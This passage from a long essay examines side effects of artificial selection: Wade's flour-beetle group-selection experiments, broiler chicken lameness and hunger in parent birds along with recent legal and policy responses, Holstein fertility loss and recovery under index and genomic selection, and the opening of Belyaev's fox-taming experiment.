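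A bigger problem for Yudkowsky's version is that some of Wade's populations ended up laying fewer eggs, which at least looks like the restraint Wynne-Edwards had in mind. These beetles seem more likely to have been less fertile than to have been holding back in any useful sense, though we cannot tell from the egg counts. Either way, selection for small populations produced reduced breeding as well as cannibalism, so the experiment does not show that it produces cannibalism instead.

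Wade also selected on a different criterion from the one in Wynne-Edwards's theory. Wynne-Edwards supposed that restrained populations would spread because they lasted longer, whereas Wade kept populations because they had few adults on the day he counted, whether or not they would have survived a famine. Yudkowsky also doesn't cite anyone who predicted that these beetles would restrain themselves, and biologists who knew how much flour beetles eat their own eggs might well have guessed otherwise. The case therefore illustrates his charge of wishful thinking but is weak evidence for it.

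Yudkowsky's broader point holds up better, and the variety of Wade's results strengthens it. People who choose a criterion tend to picture one way of meeting it, but selection favours any heritable difference that improves the score. A beetle that ate its neighbours' eggs helped to keep its population small, which made that population more likely to be selected. Muir's experiment also selected whole groups, but its criterion was survival and egg production, so a hen that killed her cage mates lowered her family's score.

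### Whether group selection worked

Defenders of group selection can reply that Wade's experiment succeeded, because he selected for small populations and got them, regardless of how the beetles kept their numbers down. Yudkowsky does not really deny this. He describes group selection as possible but very difficult in nature, and he disputes the assumption that it would produce self-sacrifice.

Later experiments support the defenders on the narrower claim. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) lists a dozen laboratory studies of group selection, most of them on flour beetles. The traits included population size, emigration rate and competitive ability. Every study found a significant response, and the responses were larger than biologists had expected from the classical models.

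Goodnight gives two likely reasons, both from a 1978 review by Wade. Early models assumed that members of successful groups would mix before forming new groups, which evens out the differences between groups in every generation. Wade had kept his groups separate, so the differences could build up. The models also assumed that each gene adds a fixed amount to a trait, regardless of the other genes present. But the size of a beetle population depends heavily on how the beetles affect one another, and selection among individuals is poor at improving these interactions.

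Goodnight tested how much interactions mattered by keeping red and confused flour beetles together. He selected whole communities for high or low population size or emigration rate in one of the two species. All four traits responded to selection. When he separated the species and measured each alone, the differences between the lines disappeared.

Finally, he housed each selected species with an unselected strain of the other. The differences in emigration reappeared, but those in population size did not. The response in population size seems to have depended on genes in both species, so he would have missed it by examining either species alone.

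Some attempts have worked less well. Selection for high or low numbers of parasitic nematodes emerging from an insect host produced a significant response in only one of three experiments. In that experiment, nematodes in the low-number lines were larger and emerged later, which resembles the slow development in some of Wade's beetles.

Goodnight reviewed the laboratory results at a symposium in 1997, with the prominent critic John Maynard Smith in the audience, and expected a turning point. According to ProSocial World, the results at first had almost no effect on opinion among evolutionary biologists. Wilson, who organised the symposium, regards this as a failure of scientific standards, because the experimenters formed groups much as groups might form in nature. That defence is not fully convincing for Wade's experiment, in which a person decided every 37 days which populations would reproduce.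 Muir and colleagues note that group selection works best when groups are small and closely related, they seldom exchange members, and failed groups leave no survivors. They write that most biologists consider this combination too rare for classical group selection to explain much cooperation in the wild.

Wade co-authored a recent attempt to settle the matter by counting the evidence. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026) identifies 280 studies that support selection at more than one level, 180 of them experiments and 100 of them studies of natural populations. The earliest is Wade's 1976 paper. According to the review, several dozen later experiments imposed group selection on laboratory populations, which generally responded within a few generations.

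The total of 280 can't show how often group selection matters when people look for it. A study counts as support if it explicitly measured selection at different levels, even if selection among individuals turned out to be stronger. The reviewers left out 166 papers that offered group selection only as a possible explanation, and they expect that studies finding no effect are under-represented. They could compare the strength of selection at the two levels for 21 studies of natural populations, and they name ten in which it was stronger among individuals than among groups.

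## Broiler chickens: fast growth, lameness and hungry parent birds

Broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, suffer mainly from their own growth, whereas caged hens and flour beetles suffered mainly from what other animals did to them. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, write that poultry breeders had selected almost entirely for body weight at a certain age. Growth rate has a heritability of about 0.4 and chickens reproduce quickly, so selection had a very large effect. In the Netherlands, the average broiler weighed 1,250 grams at slaughter in 1965, when it was 59 days old. By 1996, it weighed 1,900 grams at 44 days.

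### Separating genes from feed

Feed and housing also improved over those years, so nobody can tell from slaughter records alone how much of the change is genetic. Fortunately, some research stations have kept flocks of 1950s chickens going without selecting them. Havenstein, Ferket and Qureshi (2003), in *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers*, raised one of these strains alongside the Ross 308 of 2001, a widely used commercial broiler. They tested both strains on a typical 1957 diet and on a typical 2001 diet. The average weights at 42 days were as follows:

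| Strain | 1957 feed | 2001 feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 strain | 539 g | 578 g |
| 2001 strain | 2,126 g | 2,672 g |

Birds in the same column ate the same feed, so the difference between them is genetic. It is 1,587 grams on the old feed and 2,094 grams on the new. The total increase, from old birds on old feed to new birds on new feed, is 2,133 grams. Genes therefore account for 74% of the increase if the birds are compared on the old feed and 98% if they are compared on the new, an average of 86%. Rauw and colleagues cite 85 to 90% from an earlier experiment with a 1991 strain.

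The share varies because better feed added 39 grams to the 1957 birds but 546 grams to the modern ones. Selection seems to have produced chickens that can make use of a richer diet. Modern birds on modern feed reached 1,815 grams in 32 days, while 1957 birds on 1957 feed would have needed 101 days.

An unselected flock can still change over decades through chance or natural selection, and the Ross 308 does not descend from exactly the same birds as that flock. Neither problem could plausibly explain a fourfold difference in weight.

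Researchers at the University of Alberta later raised strains from 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same modern feed. At 42 days the birds weighed 586 grams, 1,205 grams and about 2.8 kilograms, respectively. The main breast muscle made up no more of the body in the 1978 strain than in the 1957 strain, but by 2005 its share had risen by about 80%. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* cites this experiment for a 50% fall in the feed needed per kilogram of growth. But the measured fall over 42 days was 42%, from 2.88 to 1.67 kilograms, and some of that reflects feed that the 1957 birds spilled.

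### Lameness

A young broiler's muscles grow faster than its skeleton matures, which leaves its bones, joints and ligaments prone to damage, according to *Animal Welfare and Food Safety Aspects of Confining Broiler Chickens to Cages*. *Anatomical and biomechanical traits of broiler chickens across ontogeny. Part II* reports that the breast muscles make up about 20% of the bird's weight at slaughter age and affect how it walks. Bacterial bone infections also cause lameness.

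*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) measured how common lameness was on British farms. Trained vets visited 176 flocks belonging to five companies, usually about three days before slaughter, and watched some 51,000 birds walk. They scored each bird's gait from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of birds scored 3 or more, including 3.3% that could hardly walk or could not stand.

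The threshold of 3 matters because experiments with painkillers suggest that birds with this score can be in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites studies in which lame birds walked better after being given a painkiller and chose feed that contained one. The true rate of lameness may have been higher than 27.6%, since the companies had volunteered for the survey and had already culled some of their lame birds.

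One cause of the lameness is tibial dyschondroplasia, in which cartilage at the end of the shin bone fails to turn into bone properly. Rauw and colleagues report that it affected 47.5% of birds in a 1991 commercial strain and 1.2% in a 1957 strain.

### Heart failure and muscle damage

A fast-growing bird needs a lot of oxygen, so its heart has to force more blood through lungs that have not grown to match. If the heart begins to fail under the strain, fluid can build up in the abdomen, a condition called ascites. Vets knew it from farms at high altitude, where the air contains less oxygen. Rauw and colleagues write that it has also occurred in broilers at sea level since about 1980.

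In the same comparison, 9.7% of the 1991 commercial birds had died by 42 days, compared with 2.2% of the 1957 birds. Most of the commercial birds' deaths after the third week involved ascites, leg problems or "flipovers", in which an apparently healthy bird suddenly dies.

The breast muscle can also degenerate. Parts of it may become pale and hard, which is called wooden breast, or develop white stripes of fat and scar tissue. A common explanation is that the muscle outgrows its blood supply. Published rates are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the birds' weight and on what graders count as a mild case. Rauw and colleagues wrote before these conditions were well known, but they describe a possible precursor. Chicken muscles had surprisingly few of the slow fibres that run on oxygen and many fast fibres, which can grow larger. *Fast growth rate is associated with musculoskeletal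 biomechanical imbalance* compares three strains at 3 kilograms and links fast growth to a similar disease in a back muscle.

### The hunger of the parent birds

A broiler lives for about six weeks, but its parents carry the same genes for growth and have to survive to adulthood, mate and lay eggs. Those genes act partly through appetite. Rauw and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers bred one line of chickens for high weight at eight weeks and another for low weight, and then force-fed the chicks. On their first day, low-weight chicks could take 150% more food than they ate by choice, while high-weight chicks could take no more, which suggests that the high-weight chicks already ate until their gut was full.

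The researchers also damaged the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates appetite, in hens of both lines. The low-weight hens became obese, as expected, but the high-weight hens did not. Apparently, selection had already impaired the mechanism that stops a chicken feeling hungry.

Parent birds that eat freely become too heavy to breed well. The high-weight hens laid more eggs than the low-weight hens, but 17.1% of their eggs were defective, for example with two yolks or no shell, compared with 2.4% of the low-weight hens' eggs. Farmers therefore ration the parents' feed. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* notes that rationing has become more severe, and that parent birds have lost about half their body fat in 30 years through both rationing and selection.

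Parent birds would eat until their guts were full but get much less, so they are presumably hungry for much of their lives. Lameness affects a minority of broilers, whereas rationing is routine in nearly every parent flock. Breeders reduce the conflict between growth and reproduction somewhat by keeping separate lines. They select the male lines mainly for growth and the female lines for both, and the birds on farms are crosses between them.

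### Does competition for resources explain the harms?

Rauw and colleagues explain side effects like these with resource allocation theory. An animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, and whatever it uses for one process is unavailable for the others. Natural selection favours a compromise. Suppose an animal has ten units of resources and can use each unit for either one more litter or one more offspring per litter. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25 offspring, while a split of eight and two gives only 16.

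A breeder who selects for growth favours animals that put more of their resources into growth. Traits outside the breeder's goal should lose resources first, which leaves the animal with less in reserve against disease, heat or other stress. If this is right, breeders could predict harm to any trait that needs a lot of resources and is left out of the goal, even before measuring its genetic correlation with growth.

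The evidence on immunity fits the theory fairly well. Broilers selected for fast growth produced weaker antibody responses than unselected birds. In turkeys, infection with the bacterium *Pasteurella multocida* killed 72.1% of a line selected for weight and 43.6% of an unselected line.

Competition for nutrients explains lameness and poor fertility less well. Broilers usually have as much feed as they want, and if a shortage of nutrients were damaging their legs, eating less should make the damage worse. Knowles and colleagues found signs of the opposite. Flocks walked better when they had longer nights, during which chickens stop eating. They also walked better on poor-quality pellets, probably because they ate less. Whole wheat, which takes longer to digest, had a similar effect. Rationing also improves the fertility of parent birds. For lameness, a heavy load on immature bones is a simpler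 explanation than competition for nutrients.

Defenders of the theory can reply that the scarce resource may be inside the animal. Rauw and colleagues allow for internal limits, and ascites fits this version well, with oxygen as the resource. However, if defenders can name a different shortage for each disease, the theory risks fitting any result. *Feed efficiency and resource allocation trade-offs* treats this as a serious problem, because breeders can use the theory to foresee side effects only if it makes predictions that experiments could contradict.

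### Genes, weight and housing

The best evidence for a direct genetic link comes from lines that researchers select differently and then keep in the same conditions. In one case that Rauw and colleagues cite, 28% of males from a line selected for weight at six weeks had severe dyschondroplasia, compared with 3% from a line selected for efficient use of feed. Death rates were 7.4% in the weight line and 2.0% in the efficiency line. Both lines were selected for production, so the choice of criterion made a large difference to the birds' health. Efficiency is not a safe substitute for weight, though, since other work found high rates of heart failure and ascites in fast-growing broilers that used feed efficiently.

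Lameness also increases with age. In Knowles and colleagues' statistical model, each extra day of life raised a flock's average gait score by 0.048. By that estimate, slaughtering the birds ten days earlier would lower the score by about half a point, but older birds are also heavier, and the model cannot fully separate the effects of age and weight.

*Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics* partly separates the effects of growth rate and weight by comparing fast- and slower-growing birds at nearly the same weight, about 2.3 kilograms. The slower-growing birds walked better and had fewer sores on their feet and legs. Weight alone cannot explain these differences, and the slower-growing birds were older, which would have been a disadvantage. They also had straighter legs, but more abnormalities in the growth plates, where bones lengthen. These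 bone disorders were uncommon in both groups, so the trial provides little evidence about them.

Housing can make lameness much worse. Studies cited in *Animal Welfare and Food Safety Aspects of Confining Broiler Chickens to Cages* found more gait problems in cages than on the floor, probably in part because caged birds move less. *Early-life thermal stress and mid-growth light intensity as key environmental predictors* links lameness in tropical flocks to heat early in life and to lighting. At the first visit to British farms, 8.5% of one company's birds had poor gait, compared with 22.7% to 29.7% at the other four companies. Most broilers come from two international breeding companies, so differences in management probably explain much of this gap.

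The harm does not divide neatly between genes and housing. An extra hour of darkness lowered the average gait score by 0.079, probably by slowing growth. Slowing growth would make little sense as a remedy if the birds' genes did not make them grow so fast. Skin sores likewise require both wet litter and a bird that sits on it much of the time.

### What breeders knew

Breeders did not set out to produce lame chickens, but a side effect that surprises them at first can become one they knowingly accept as evidence accumulates. The appearance of ascites at sea level may well have surprised breeders in 1980, but it could no longer have done so by 1998, when Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications on side effects in broilers, pigs and dairy cattle.

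Breeders had evidence of the damage to reproduction much earlier. A 1967 paper reported that the share of fertile eggs that hatched had fallen by 1.11% per generation over 15 generations of selection for weight, and a 1968 paper described hens ovulating erratically. Later breeders kept selecting for growth and rationed feed to deal with the consequences.

Turkeys are an even clearer example of breeders noticing a side effect and working around it. Males became so heavy that they injured females when mating, so breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination, which let them keep selecting for weight.

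Breeders also had practical reasons for their early emphasis on growth. A bird's weight takes seconds to measure, whereas heart disease may not be visible until the bird dies. Competition probably contributed too, since a company that gave up some growth for better legs risked losing customers to one that did not. These reasons help explain the choice, but they do not mean that the later harm was unforeseen.

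### The breeding companies' defence

Breeding companies say they no longer select for growth alone. They have added leg and heart health to their selection indexes, which are weighted sums of several traits, and they point out that growth often has only a modest genetic correlation with leg and heart problems.

A modest correlation can still do considerable harm if breeders ignore it. Suppose that growth has a heritability of 0.4, the tendency to lameness has a heritability of 0.1, and the unfavourable genetic correlation between them is only 0.2. By the formula for a correlated response, breeding from the fastest-growing 5% raises the tendency to lameness by

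2.06 × 0.63 × 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.08 standard deviations per generation.

After 12 generations at that rate, the rise is about one standard deviation. If birds become lame once a normally distributed tendency passes a threshold, and 5% were lame at the start, about 26% would be lame by the end. These numbers are invented, but they show why "modest" should not reassure anyone about a trait that breeders leave out of their selection criteria.

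But a weak correlation also makes it easier to improve both traits together. The companies' point is therefore better evidence that they could have avoided much of the harm than that the harm was small.

There are some signs that breeding has helped. The 1991 strain died at more than four times the rate of the 1957 strain, but Havenstein and colleagues found that the 2001 strain died at only about double the 1957 strain's rate. The experiments took place in different years, so the improvement may not be entirely genetic. Knowles and colleagues found that flocks made up entirely of one company's breed would score 0.24 better for gait than flocks of its competitor's. A farmer would have to reduce stocking density by 18.5 kilograms of chicken per square metre, when the average was 31.3, to get the same benefit from giving birds more space. Leg health thus seems to differ enough, even among fast-growing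 breeds, for the choice of breed to matter, though more than a quarter of the birds in the survey walked badly.

### Slower-growing breeds

Many welfare researchers doubt that adjusting the index will be enough and favour breeds that grow more slowly. In *Impacts of Enrichment Type (Hut vs. Platform) on Chronic Stress and Anxiety*, a six-strain experiment from 2026, the fast strains gained more than 77 grams a day and the slow ones less than 52. Large American producers use none of those slow strains. Cost is an obvious reason, because farmers have to house and feed slow-growing birds for longer. At the growth rates in *Fast growth rate is associated with musculoskeletal biomechanical imbalance*, a fast bird needs about 36 days to gain 3 kilograms and the slowest strain about 68.

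Slower-growing breeds generally walked better in the trials, but some evidence points the other way. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, a Danish study, found leg disorders in more than 10% of the birds that died or that farmers killed, with no significant difference between types of production. These figures cover only dead birds, so they do not show that living birds were equally lame. If fewer slow-growing birds die overall, the same percentage with leg disorders would also mean fewer such deaths in the whole flock.

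### Courts and governments

English law allows farmers to keep an animal only if they can reasonably expect, from its genes or physical characteristics, that this won't harm its health or welfare. The campaign group The Humane League UK argued that the government had misinterpreted this rule by permitting fast-growing chickens. The group lost in the High Court in 2023 and again on appeal in December 2024.

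The appeal judges nevertheless read the rule quite strictly. The official summary of the Court of Appeal's *Humane League UK v Secretary of State* (2024) says the rule prohibits keeping a breed whose inherited characteristics cause harm that better conditions cannot mitigate, even if the breed is more productive. The judges did not decide whether fast-growing chickens meet this description, because the scientific evidence was in dispute and the campaigners had stopped asking for a ruling on it. The government held that there was no scientific proof that these birds routinely suffer health problems, according to Farmers Weekly's *Appeals judge throws out case against modern broiler rearing*. The British Poultry Council, an industry body, welcomed the ruling in *Conventional poultry production crucial to UK food security* (2024) as an acknowledgement of the industry's expertise, which reads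 too much into a judgment that did not settle the science.

The court's test will be hard to apply to lameness. Longer nights reduce lameness, so a farmer could argue that better conditions mitigate the harm. Campaigners could reply that long nights help only by preventing the birds from growing as fast as their genes allow. Producers may find the parent birds harder to defend, because even with better housing they must either let the birds become overweight or keep them hungry.

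Campaigners have now turned to local authorities, which are responsible for prosecutions. In *Bred to suffer* (2026), Edie Bowles, a solicitor whose organisation acts for The Humane League, describes complaints to five authorities. She writes that investigators saw signs of bone and circulatory disorders on some farms where general conditions were not a major concern. That is relevant to the court's test, but footage alone cannot establish that the breed caused the disorders. The complaints ask the authorities to obtain growth, veterinary and post-mortem records.

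Denmark may go further and ban the birds. Its parliament rejected a proposal to prohibit the Ross 308 in 2024, partly because the government wanted a European solution. By October 2026 several parties supported a ban on producing what Danes call "turbo chickens", according to B.T.'s *Bred skare af partier vil forbyde turbokyllinger* (2026). B.T.'s *Minister vil arbejde for forbud mod turbokyllinger i Danmark* (2026) reports that the animal welfare minister, Christian Rabjerg Madsen, then said he would work for a ban, after a broadcaster secretly filmed a farm that gave its chickens three hours of darkness a day instead of the required six. The footage therefore showed poor husbandry as well as the effects of the breed, and banning the breed would not by itself correct the lighting. The government has also called for a ban across the European Union, according to Jucan's *Danemarca vrea să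 interzică puii cu creștere „turbo”* (2026).

Elsewhere, companies have acted before governments. Connor Jackson, who runs the campaign group Anima, writes in Restaurant Online's *Denmark is moving to ban frankenchickens. UK food businesses should take note* (2026) that Norway's chicken industry will stop using fast-growing breeds by the end of 2027. He says that Dutch retailers have already stopped selling these breeds, but that they still make up about nine in ten chickens eaten in Britain.

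Danish producers warn that a national ban would let imported birds take over the market (Andersen, 2026, in *L&F Fjerkræ*). At the end of November 2026, Attrup (2026) wrote in *Turboexit* that a production ban now looked likely, although a ban on imports had proved impossible. Denmark produces about 70 million Ross 308 chickens a year, and the industry is asking for a long transition.

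## Dairy cattle: fertility lost to milk yield and then bred back

Like broiler breeders, dairy breeders damaged one trait by selecting for another, but they later changed their selection criterion to repair it. The clearest case is the Holstein, which makes up about four fifths of the American dairy herd. A cow gives milk only after calving, so farmers want her pregnant again within a few months. The usual measure of her fertility is "days open", the number of days from calving to her next conception.

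Between 1964 and 2004, the average US Holstein's annual milk yield rose 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. By the end of that period, cows took about 30 days longer to conceive, according to Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019), in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*. In *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs* (2016), the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which calculates the official US breeding values, reports an increase of 37 days between 1960 and 2000 and attributes about 75% of it to genetics.

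As with broilers, an unselected line helps separate the effects of breeding from those of changes in farming. The University of Minnesota stopped selecting one line of Holsteins in 1964 and kept it under the same management as a line selected for milk. Milk yield and pregnancy rate did not change in the unselected line, but both followed the national trend in the selected line. As Ma and colleagues conclude, the loss of fertility was mainly a correlated response to selection for milk. The evidence comes from a single university's cattle, but the selected line is unlikely to have matched the national trend so closely by chance.

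### Why the decline was hard to see and to stop

In *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*, VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004) used records of about a million Holsteins born in the early 1990s to estimate a genetic correlation of 0.38 between milk yield and days open. More days open means lower fertility. The correlation that a farmer could observe was only 0.11. High-yielding cows were barely slower to conceive than their herd mates, so comparing cows within a herd gave little warning that breeding for yield would reduce fertility.

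The heritability of days open was also only 0.037, compared with 0.264 for milk yield. Hot weather, illness or a badly timed insemination could easily hide a cow's genetic merit. The standard deviation for a closely related measure was 75 days. If breeders select for milk at an intensity of 1.4, the formula for a correlated response gives

CR = 1.4 × 0.51 × 0.19 × 0.38 × 75 = 3.9 days per generation.

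Breeders would not notice an increase of four days per generation among cows that differ by months, but over 40 years, or about seven generations of traditional dairy breeding, it would add up to nearly a month. This matches the real decline in fertility partly by luck, because breeders selected bulls much more strictly than cows.

Low heritability also made the damage slow to repair. If a breeder chose parents that conceived 20 days sooner than average, the offspring would conceive less than a day sooner. Bulls have no days open, so breeders have to judge them by their daughters. By the standard formula, accounting for half the variation in bulls' breeding values takes about 12 daughters per bull when a trait's heritability is 0.30, and about 100 when it is 0.04.

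VanRaden and colleagues quote a 1986 warning by the geneticist A. E. Freeman that continued selection for production "may depress reproduction to where selection on reproduction may be necessary". Freeman also asked whether new reproductive techniques might make such selection unnecessary. Physiologists developed some, including ways to synchronise cows' cycles, but fertility kept falling. American milk-recording organisations had held data on days open (the days from calving to conception) for years, but geneticists did not evaluate it routinely because the trait's heritability was low.

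### Selecting for two traits at once

The standard tool for balancing traits is the selection index, which gives each animal a single score. Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, set out what a breeder must know to calculate the weights: the economic value of each trait, its standard deviation and heritability, and the observable and genetic correlations between traits. In modern notation the weights are

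b = P⁻¹Ga

P contains the variances and covariances of the records, G contains the genetic variances and covariances, and a contains the economic values. The formula gives less weight to records that predict breeding value poorly, and it uses each trait's record as evidence about the other traits.

An idealised example shows how much an index can achieve. Suppose a breeder knows every animal's breeding values for milk (M) and fertility (F) exactly. Both are in standard units, and the genetic correlation between them is −0.4. The breeder ranks animals by M + wF, where w is the weight on fertility relative to milk. For each unit of selection intensity, the responses are

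milk: (1 − 0.4w) / √(1 + w² − 0.8w)

fertility: (w − 0.4) / √(1 + w² − 0.8w)

| Weight on fertility (w) | Change in milk | Change in fertility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −0.40 |
| 0.4 | +0.92 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.75 | +0.31 |
| 1 | +0.55 | +0.55 |

A weight of 0.4 holds fertility steady and keeps 92% of the gain in milk. The loss is small because the breeder gives up only the animals that combine high yield with poor fertility. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a genetic correlation of only −0.18 between pregnancy rate and protein yield. At that value, holding fertility steady would reduce the gain by less than 2%.

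In practice, breeders estimate breeding values much less accurately for fertility than for milk. Suppose instead that they have one record of each trait per cow, with the heritabilities and correlations that VanRaden and colleagues found. An index that holds fertility steady then keeps only about 64% of the milk gain. Without fertility records or other information about fertility genes, no choice of weights can protect fertility. Poor information about fertility, rather than the genetic conflict itself, therefore accounts for much of the milk gain lost by holding fertility steady. The example also leaves out all other traits and assumes that the correlation stays the same as selection proceeds.

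An index prevents fertility from declining only if the breeder gives fertility enough weight. In the example, fertility declines at any weight below 0.4. If fertility is worth less than that to the farmer, letting it decline is more profitable.

### Putting longevity and fertility into the index

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published its first economic index in 1971, which included only milk and fat. USDA (2025) lists how the weights have changed since then, and the table shows some of them as percentages of the total. The rest of the weight goes to traits such as udder shape, calving ease and feed intake.

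| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Productive life | Daughter pregnancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100 | – | – |
| 1994 | 74 | 20 | – |
| 2003 | 55 | 11 | 7 |
| 2010 | 35 | 22 | 11 |
| 2025 | 39 | 12 | 3 |

Productive life is how long a cow stays in the milking herd. Farmers often cull cows that fail to conceive, and the genetic correlation between productive life and days open (the time from calving to conception) was −0.59, so selecting for longer productive life also favoured fertile cows. VanRaden and colleagues think this may have slowed the decline in fertility before anyone selected for fertility directly.

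Daughter pregnancy rate, which the US began to evaluate in 2003, is the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that become pregnant in each 21-day cycle. Each extra percentage point corresponds to about four fewer days between calving and conception. The first evaluations used records of more than 40 million calvings since 1960. The weight on pregnancy rate in USDA's selection index has fallen since 2010, partly because USDA added related measures of conception, which now have another 3% of the weight.

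At least 13 other countries already evaluated cow fertility when the US started. *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports that Denmark, Finland and Sweden had included fertility in their selection index since 1994, and that the genetic trend for fertility in Nordic Holstein bulls has risen. This suggests that American breeders could have acted earlier too. However, Denmark and Sweden also had more detailed breeding records than the US, so their earlier start did not depend only on different priorities.

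### Genomic selection

Even with fertility in the index, breeders had to wait years for a bull's daughters to grow up, calve and conceive again. Genomic selection removed most of that delay. Geneticists first take DNA from many animals with known performance, either their own or their daughters', and estimate how variants at tens of thousands of points in the genome relate to each trait. They can then test a newborn calf's DNA and add up the estimated effects of its variants to predict its breeding values.

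Genomic prediction helps most with traits that have low heritability, because it draws on records from a whole population instead of a few close relatives. Official US genomic evaluations began in January 2009. By 2021, 71% of artificial inseminations in US dairy herds used bulls that had no milking daughters yet, according to CDCB's *The Effect of Genomics*.

García-Ruiz and colleagues examined the early results in 2016, and *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle* (Guinan, 2021) summarises their findings. The average age of a bull's parents at his birth fell from seven years for sires and four for dams to about two and a half for both. Annual genetic gain rose up to twofold for milk production and up to fourfold for traits of low heritability, including fertility and productive life. In Holsteins, the fertility trend went from nearly flat to clearly favourable.

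### How far fertility has recovered

Later official figures were less encouraging. Every five years, CDCB compares the average genetic merit of newer and older cows. The Holstein figures below come from The Bullvine's copy of the 2020 table and from CDCB's *2025 Genetic Base Change*. They are "transmitting abilities", which are half of breeding values because a parent passes on half its genes.

| Cows compared | Milk | Productive life | Pregnancy rate |
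|---|---|---|---|
| Born 2015 and 2010 | +492 lb | +1.86 months | +0.24 points |
| Born 2020 and 2015 | +752 lb | +2.31 months | −0.21 points |

The first row implies that the newer cows would conceive about two days sooner. The second implies that the next five years almost cancelled this gain. Yet the conception rate per insemination improved genetically by 0.45 points over those five years, and farmers were seeing better fertility in their herds.

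CDCB began a review in 2024 and found a fault in how fertility was measured. Farmers deliberately wait after calving before they inseminate a cow. CDCB's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) explains that the old formula used a wait of 50 days for every farmer. When a farmer chose to wait longer, the extra days were counted as poor fertility, and the farmer's decision could appear in the model's results as a genetic change.

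In August 2026, CDCB began to use waiting periods calculated for each herd and year, along with other corrections, and the genetic trend turned upwards. Young Holstein bulls averaged −0.60 points for pregnancy rate under the old system and +0.67 under the new one, according to CDCB's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026). The same bulls scored higher because the measurement had improved, and the revision "does not mean biology has suddenly improved" (CDCB, *August 2026 Evaluations*).

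Breeders had therefore spent about two decades selecting partly on farmers' scheduling decisions. The fault also casts some doubt on the estimate that genetics caused 75% of the earlier decline, since that figure came from the old evaluations. It does not affect the Minnesota comparison, because both lines were managed the same way.

The decline has stopped and probably reversed, but these figures do not show that Holsteins have regained their 1964 fertility. The current index is designed to maximise a farmer's expected profit, not to restore that fertility, and USDA states that the index assigns no monetary value to animal welfare. Using the old evaluations, USDA predicted that a decade of selection on the index would raise the breeding value for milk by 1,537 pounds and leave the breeding value for pregnancy rate almost unchanged (−0.2 points).

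### What the repair required

Farmers could hardly miss infertility, since a cow that fails to conceive costs them money. Less obvious harms got attention later. The cows selected for milk in Minnesota also had higher veterinary costs, but the US index did not include resistance to specific diseases until 2018.

The recovery in fertility also depended on records from a very large number of animals. By April 2026, the US evaluations used 103.5 million fertility records, and the national database held DNA results from over 12 million animals. A breeder with a few hundred cows could not have estimated such a weakly inherited trait accurately enough to select for it.

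The correction was also slow. Seventeen years passed between Freeman's warning and the first US fertility evaluation, and Guinan observes that a trait's trend often takes about six more years to turn after the trait enters the index. Shorter generations have since made correction faster, but they would also let a new side effect build up faster.

Finally, the genes needed for recovery still existed. Ma and colleagues compared the unselected line with modern Holsteins and estimated that selection had affected about 40% of the genome, but they found no variant that selection had made universal. In one gene associated with fertility, the variant that was usual in 1964 had fallen in frequency from 99% to 39%. Breeders can make a rare variant common again as long as it has not disappeared from the breed.

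Inbreeding threatens this last condition. Genomic rankings encourage farmers everywhere to use the same few families of bulls, and generations are now short. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that average inbreeding among genotyped North American Holsteins was 12% for animals born in 2011 and 15% for those born in 2016. An inbred animal is more likely to inherit the same harmful recessive variant from both parents, and inbreeding tends to reduce fertility and yield. In an example from CDCB, adjusting for inbreeding takes 302 pounds off a bull's predicted milk value of 673 pounds.

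Guinan calls the rise in inbreeding alarming and suggests giving inbreeding a negative weight when ranking bulls. The breed still has useful variation, though. Cole and Null, in *Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle*, estimate that even a conservative upper limit for milk is 2.6 times the best value yet predicted from any Holstein's DNA. That leaves plenty of room for higher yields, but some rare variants worth keeping could still be lost.

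## Belyaev's foxes: tameness and the traits said to come with it

The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev bred foxes for tameness alone, to see what else would change. He was interested in the side effects, which were a hindrance to breeders of hens, broilers and dairy cattle. Like Charles Darwin before him, he had noticed that many kinds of domesticated mammal have floppy ears, curled tails, white patches or long breeding seasons, which their wild relatives mostly lack. Biologists now call this set of traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev suspected that people had kept the animals that tolerated them, and that most of these traits had followed as a correlated response, without anyone needing to select for them.

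### Selecting for tameness

The experiment began in 1959 at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, and Lyudmila Trut soon became its lead researcher. It nearly ended the same year, because the Soviet authorities were hostile to genetics. According to *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018), Nikita Khrushchev visited intending to close the institute, but his daughter Rada, a trained biologist, talked him out of it.

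Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes the method. Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. Each pup took the test once in a cage and once in an enclosure, where it could approach either the person or other pups. The experimenters repeated this every month until the pup was six or seven months old, and then put it in one of three classes:

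- Class III foxes fled or bit when someone handled them;
- Class II foxes let people handle them but showed no friendliness;
- Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined at people.

By the sixth generation, some pups were friendlier than Class I required, so the researchers added a class, the "domesticated elite", for pups that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. In the table, the shares of elite pups for the first two generations listed come from Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog* (2017), and the rest come from Trut.

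| Generation | Elite share |
|---|---|
| 6 | about 2% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
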